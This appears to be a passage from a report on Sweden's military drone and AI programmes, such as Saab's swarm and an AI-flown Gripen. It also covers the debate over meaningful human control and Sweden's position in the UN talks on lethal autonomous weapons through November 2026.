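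Little of this requires AI, since a person can steer a drone by video. Autonomy is useful largely against jamming, because a drone that can follow its target unaided does not need a radio link for the last part of its flight. FOI expected both sides to start using drones with autonomous targeting on a larger scale in the autumn and winter of 2025. Officials said human operators would still decide on the use of force. An operator can do that by choosing the target before the link fails, but cannot call the drone back afterwards.

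Sweden cannot simply copy Ukraine's drones, partly because of the cold. *Drone research for the SwAF* (Forssell, 2025) lists FOI projects, mostly in aeronautical engineering, on detecting and removing ice on small drones, flight control for quadcopters, propulsion and how visible a drone is to sensors. Forssell expects demand for more automation, shorter development cycles and lower cost, but also expects drones to become more capable, robust and expensive. If they do become expensive, Sweden will struggle to field as many as Ukraine does.

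An earlier FOI report on military medicine covers uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats that could deliver medical supplies and blood. FOI also works with FMV and the Armed Forces on Demo Ucav, a demonstration project on using drones in combat and protecting against them. It is meant to build knowledge and test technology for later systems, according to UAS Vision's *Project Demo UCAV Boosts Sweden’s Unmanned Systems Development*.

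### One soldier and a hundred drones

In January 2025 Defence Minister Pål Jonson presented a drone swarm at the annual security conference in Sälen. Saab had written the software for the Armed Forces in a programme that also involved FMV and FOI. AIAA's *Saab Providing Drone Swarming Capability for Sweden’s Armed Forces* (2025), citing Aviation Week, reports that the software lets one soldier control up to 100 intelligence-gathering drones, each weighing less than 25 kilograms. According to heise online's *Military drone swarm technology from Saab*, a swarm can mix different types of drones, and larger ones can join it. The Finnish broadcaster MTV Uutiset wrote of thousands of drones, but the lower figure is more credible because Aviation Week attributes it to defence officials.

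One person cannot steer 100 drones individually, since instructing each one for five seconds would take more than eight minutes. The operator of a swarm normally gives the whole group a task, such as searching a forest or watching a road. Software then divides the area, plans the routes, keeps the drones apart and fills the gap when one drops out. Saab has not said publicly how much of this its system does without human help.

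When drones fly themselves, the operator still has to review their reports. If each drone raises one false alarm an hour, 100 drones produce one every 36 seconds, which would leave little time to examine a real target. The number of drones one soldier can use therefore depends heavily on how well the software filters those reports. The officers in FOI's wargames had reached a similar limit with far fewer machines.

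Saab told Defense News that it had developed the technology in "a very short period" and that other NATO countries were interested, according to C4ISRNET's *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (2025). Janes reports that Jonson said the swarm would be tested in Arctic Strike 2025, an exercise where NATO was to try out new technology in the far north. Neither Saab nor the Armed Forces appear to have published the results, so it is unclear how many drones flew, whether anyone jammed them, or whether combat units have the system in late 2026. The government's purchase of unmanned systems in January 2026 does not show that units have it, since an army can buy drones without the software that flies them as a swarm.

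Most of the swarm's development took place in 2024, the year Sweden joined NATO, but Jonson credited the war with speeding up innovation. NATO provided a place to test the swarm and possible customers for it.

### What human control would require

All these systems raise the question of how much a person must know and be able to do to count as controlling a weapon. Amanda Musco Eklund addressed this question in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), a master's thesis written at FOI for the Armed Forces. Musco Eklund compared how states, the Red Cross and campaign groups used the term "meaningful human control" and found seven recurring elements. The table interprets what each element means in practice.

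| Element | What an operator or commander would have to do |
| --- | --- |
| Control of the context | Limit the area, duration, types of target and force |
| Understanding the weapon | Know what it may take for a target and where it fails |
| Understanding the environment | Know who is in the area and notice when civilians enter |
| Predictability and reliability | Foresee the effects and know how likely a failure is |
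| Supervision and intervention | Follow the operation and be able to change or stop it |
| Accountability | Decide on the use of force and answer for it |
| Ethics and human dignity | Keep moral responsibility for the use of force |

One person need not do all of this. A fighter pilot may know little about a target that others selected, so other people in the military organisation can have some of the understanding. Musco Eklund also suggests that predictability may be the overall goal, which the other elements help to achieve.

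The sharpest dispute was over whether operators must be able to intervene at any point, as the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of researchers, wanted. Musco Eklund tests this requirement against BONUS, an artillery shell developed in Sweden and France. The shell releases two submunitions over a chosen area. Each one searches for an object that matches a stored target profile, detonates if it finds one and otherwise destroys itself. Nobody can stop the weapon after firing. The gunners exercise their control beforehand, when they choose the area and the target profile, check the weather and calculate the trajectory. If meaningful human control required the ability to intervene at any point, BONUS would fail the requirement even though it is an accepted weapon.

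This is a good argument against requiring control at every moment, but it does not justify every weapon that selects its own targets. A BONUS submunition searches a small area for seconds, whereas a drone that circles over a town for hours leaves time for civilians to arrive after the commander has made the legal judgement. The Red Cross similarly objected that the user of such a weapon does not know exactly when, where or what it will attack. The United States held that people can make the necessary legal judgements before they activate the weapon. On that view, people still make Tjörnhammar's moral decisions, but they make them earlier, when the commander knows less.

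Besides the law of armed conflict, Musco Eklund considered the European Convention on Human Rights, which also applies in peacetime. Force must then be absolutely necessary to protect someone from violence or for a few other listed aims. One case discussed concerns mines and automatic-firing devices on East Germany's border that killed people trying to escape. Such devices cannot judge whether a killing is necessary. This matters for Sweden because sabotage in the Baltic Sea has drawn military patrols into situations short of war. Someone has to determine which body of law applies before an autonomous weapon is used there.

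The thesis concluded that "meaningful human control" was still too poorly defined to base regulation on, though its elements were a useful starting point. FOI's later experiments suggest that one of those elements would be especially hard to meet, because the officers in Halmstad and Skövde thought it took too long to check a language model's answers about written orders, and an operator supervising an attack may have only seconds.

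## Sweden's position on autonomous weapons at the UN

At the UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), Sweden has argued that states should prohibit those that cannot be used lawfully and regulate the rest. LAWS are, broadly, weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. In September 2025, Sweden joined a group of states that said they were ready to negotiate. It has been less clear about whether negotiations should produce a binding treaty.

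### Why one state can block the talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its five protocols set rules on undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. A binding agreement on LAWS would most naturally be a sixth protocol, which would apply only to the states that chose to join it.

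The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state objects. One state can block a proposal that the other 127 support, and it can also block an agenda or a list of speakers. Consensus keeps the major military powers in the talks because other states cannot outvote them, but it also lets the states with the most to lose from a new rule block it.

In 2023 the parties told a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or something voluntary. The group met formally for 30 days over three years, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft known as the rolling text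 and revised it from session to session.

### What the rolling text proposed

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, characterises a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if an operator sets the target's parameters in advance, or if it only destroys objects. The characterisation does not mention AI. On a plain reading, the characterisation would include the BONUS artillery shell, whose submunitions find their own targets, although the text leaves room to exclude some types of weapon later.

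The text then follows what diplomats call the two-tier approach. One tier prohibits the use of LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, by nature cause unnecessary suffering, or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL). It also prohibits using LAWS if their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. Most of this restates existing law, so the prohibitions would mainly make it harder for a state to argue that the law is unclear.

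The other tier regulates LAWS that can be lawful. It requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure through measures such as these:

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- no significant change to the mission parameters by the system itself, for example through learning during the mission
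- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it disables itself
- use only against military objects within a defined perimeter

"Context-appropriate" means the amount of human control depends on the situation. A ship's defensive gun on the open sea may need less supervision than a drone over a town. This flexibility makes the phrase acceptable to more states, but it largely leaves the state using the weapon to decide how much control is appropriate. Russia accepts that human control matters and wants each state to choose its form.

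### Would an AI-flown Gripen count?

In the Centaur tests, software flew a Gripen E, tracked an opponent and proposed a shot, while the pilot decided whether to fire. The software does much of the identifying and some of the selecting, but a human operator intervenes in selecting and engaging the target. A Gripen E used this way is therefore not a LAWS under the rolling text.

If the software could instead fire at any hostile fighter in a given area without the pilot's decision, it would perform all three tasks. The aircraft would then be a LAWS, even though somebody chose the area and the type of target beforehand. The same would be true with a pilot on board who took no part in the attack.

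Some cases fall in between. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records that the draft before the GGE on 31 August 2026 excluded a system when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the "specific target or specific group of targets". The table applies the December text together with that clause.

| What happens | Who selects the target | Who engages it | LAWS? |
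| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software proposes a shot, pilot fires | Pilot, on the software's advice | Pilot | No |
| Controller picks out one aircraft on the radar, software attacks it | Controller | Software | No |
| Software fires unless the pilot objects within a few seconds | Software | Software | Probably yes |
| Software fires at any hostile fighter in the area | Software | Software | Yes |

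The word "can" in the characterisation means that a strict reader could call an aircraft a LAWS if its software is able to fire alone, even when the pilot makes every decision. Centaur's design already allows for software that fires, so the version that waits for the pilot and the version that fires by itself might differ by little more than a setting. States would probably have to look at how a system is configured and whether a crew can change that in flight.

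The opposite problem arises when a pilot accepts every proposal within two seconds. The aircraft still falls outside the characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems, so the extra measures for those systems do not apply, even though the pilot's decision may add almost nothing. International humanitarian law still applies to the attack, but the text's weapon categories do not depend on the quality of the human decision.

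The fully autonomous Gripen would not be illegal just because it is a LAWS. Over the sea in wartime, it could satisfy several of the measures fairly easily. A commander can confine it to an area, its fuel limits how long it can operate, and the number of missiles on board limits how many times it can engage. Its neural network can also stay fixed during the flight. Telling military from civilian aircraft would be harder. If the software mistook one civilian aircraft in 10,000 for an enemy and encountered 500 a day, it would make that mistake about every 20 days, which would be unacceptable on a peacetime patrol over the Baltic. The same software might be lawful to use in a closed area with no civilian traffic.

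### From discussion to negotiation

Sweden's position has become more ambitious since 2021. In a statement that December to the Sixth Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), Sweden (2021) called meaningful human control "of utmost importance" and said it should apply throughout a weapon's life cycle. It also said that humans must always be responsible for decisions to apply force. But it asked only for continued discussion and a longer mandate for the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), not for a treaty or a ban.

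In July 2022, two months after applying to join NATO, Sweden proposed a two-tier approach to autonomous weapons in a joint working paper with Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. Sweden repeated its support in the week it joined the alliance, in its statement *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2024). It called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) "the appropriate international forum" and regretted that the parties had not given the group 20 days of meetings that year. The short statement does not mention meaningful human control.

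The largest step came on 5 September 2025, when Sweden and 41 other states said in Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) that the rolling text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and that they were ready to move ahead within the CCW. The statement uses the compromise phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It refers throughout to "an instrument", so a state could sign the statement without committing itself to a binding treaty.

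NATO membership does not seem to have kept Sweden from signing, since a government worried about the American reaction could easily have stayed off the list. Of the 42 states that signed, 16 were NATO members, half the alliance. They included all five Nordic countries, France and Germany, but not Poland, the three Baltic states, the United Kingdom or the United States.

Sweden made at least five statements at the GGE's March 2026 session, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 31 August it joined an updated version of the joint statement, which welcomed the "substantial and positive evolution" of the text. The list Brazil read out that day included 18 NATO members.

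The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has also taken up autonomous weapons. Sweden voted for the Assembly's first resolution on them in December 2023, which passed by 152 votes to 4. It also spoke at the informal consultations in New York on 12 May 2025 (Reaching Critical Will, *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports even wider support for a later resolution. Majorities this large include states that oppose a treaty, so a vote in favour is weak evidence of what a state wants in one. The joint statements are better evidence of Sweden's position.

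### A weaker text in September 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted its report by consensus at the end of its last session, in early September 2026. For the first time, all the parties accepted a working characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and they agreed that complying with the law requires control and human judgement. The report also keeps measures against bias and the principle that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

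The report had lost much of its detail. At the preparatory meeting the following week, Brazil complained that it no longer mentioned reliability, predictability or traceability, and no longer included the prohibition on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated or limited. Norway regretted the loss of the requirement that a human authorise significant changes to a mission, and Ireland regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of legal reviews of modified weapons. Austria said a few delegations had introduced many of the changes at the last minute.

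Some of these losses are odd because NATO's own principles for military AI, which the United States accepted in 2021, include reliability and traceability. Yet Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes both countries as having gradually weakened the September text. A government may accept a principle as a political commitment among allies and still resist it in a document that could become a treaty.

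Sweden's reaction was mild. In the general debate at the same preparatory meeting, it welcomed the consensus and looked forward to building on it in November, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). Sweden called the CCW a "relevant and effective forum". It did not ask for a negotiating mandate or a binding instrument, or mention what had been removed from the text.

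Norway, a NATO member since 1949, asked that week for a negotiating mandate and said a binding instrument should be one of the aims. New Zealand, Ireland and Austria were at least as direct. NATO membership therefore does not easily explain Sweden's caution. Sweden had also endorsed a separate European Union statement, so it may have seen less need to repeat the case for negotiations itself.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

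Automated Decision Research found that by September, 76 states supported negotiations on the basis of the text. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. According to Løvold, a clear majority there backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Politico's report that, according to two EU diplomats, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Of the states that resisted, the United States, Britain and Turkey are Sweden's NATO allies.

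The draft's wording grew weaker through the last night. It first referred to a "protocol", then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and later omitted the presumption. At about two in the morning, the draft was a mandate to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and by half past three the draft contained neither.

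The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and a group of experts will report back in 2028. Løvold, who favours a treaty, called this a setback. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, gave a more hopeful account. The new mandate goes a little further than the old one, because the group now has to work on an instrument rather than on elements of one. But it does not promise prohibitions, and any party can still stop the instrument from becoming binding. A treaty by 2028 looks unlikely unless Russia and the United States change their positions.

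The published accounts of the conference do not describe Sweden's position, though they do describe those of France, which wanted a mix of binding and non-binding parts, and Germany, which preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Sweden usually endorses the EU's statement and adds only a few remarks, but the EU was excluded from this conference, so there was no EU statement to endorse.

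Halfway through the week, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). It is unclear whether Sweden was one of them. Sweden probably supported a mandate to negotiate, since it had twice signed statements supporting one, but those statements do not show whether it wanted the outcome to be binding.

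### The argument at home

In Sweden, the dispute is largely about what would make a ban effective. An expert working group has reported on how the country should pursue an effective international ban. Opposition parties have submitted motions to the Riksdag proposing a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and the Swedish Peace and Arbitration Society has criticised the government for doing too little to bring one about. The government has responded by working through the CCW and the two-tier approach.

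Sweden and its critics do not always mean the same thing by a ban. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would go further than the two-tier approach and prohibit some weapons that could be lawful. For example, the rolling text would regulate the Gripen that fires by itself in a closed area over the sea, while a full ban would outlaw it. Sweden can therefore say it supports prohibitions while rejecting the ban its critics want.

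States also disagree about the forum. Singapore argued for the CCW at the preparatory meeting, saying that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that have significant capabilities. For Sweden the argument is partly military, since a treaty that Russia did not join would restrict Swedish weapons but not Russian ones.

Supporters of a separate treaty can cite the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions as precedents. In both cases, states that could not get a ban in the CCW negotiated one elsewhere, and Sweden joined. The major military powers did not, but campaigners credit the treaties with making the weapons less acceptable even among non-members. That effect has limits, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to leave the mine treaty in 2025 because of the threat from Russia.

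The November result weakens the government's case for relying on the CCW alone. That case was strongest while Russia and the United States seemed like they might accept binding rules there, but both have now shown how determined they are to avoid them. A treaty outside the CCW would have a better chance of containing real prohibitions. Sweden would then have to decide whether to give up weapons that its main adversary keeps, a choice it has not yet had to make because the CCW decides by consensus.

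### Who reviews Swedish weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires Sweden to review new weapons, whatever the outcome of the UN talks in Geneva. This duty begins when a state studies a weapon, before it buys one.

Sweden's standing Delegation for International Law Review of Weapons Projects (*Delegationen för folkrättslig granskning av vapenprojekt*) reviews whether weapons projects comply with international law. The government appoints its members, who include experts in law, military affairs, medicine and weapons technology. The Armed Forces, FMV and other agencies notify it of their projects. If a weapon does not meet the requirements, the delegation can call on the agency to change the design, consider an alternative or restrict how units may use the weapon. Changes are cheapest early on, so it helps if an agency reports a project while it is still a study.

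Not all of Sweden's allies are bound by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Turkey has not joined the protocol, and in August it objected for that reason to wording in the draft report that came from Article 36. The parts that the Group of Governmental Experts could not agree on also included the rules on modified weapons. The December text had asked states to review any modification that significantly affected how a lethal autonomous weapons system identifies, selects and engages targets.

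That question matters a great deal for software that companies keep retraining, because each weekly version of Centaur could behave differently from the last. A small delegation could not study every version in depth, but it could approve fixed limits on what the agent may do and tests that each new version has to pass. A change that let the agent fire without the pilot would go beyond those limits and need a new review.
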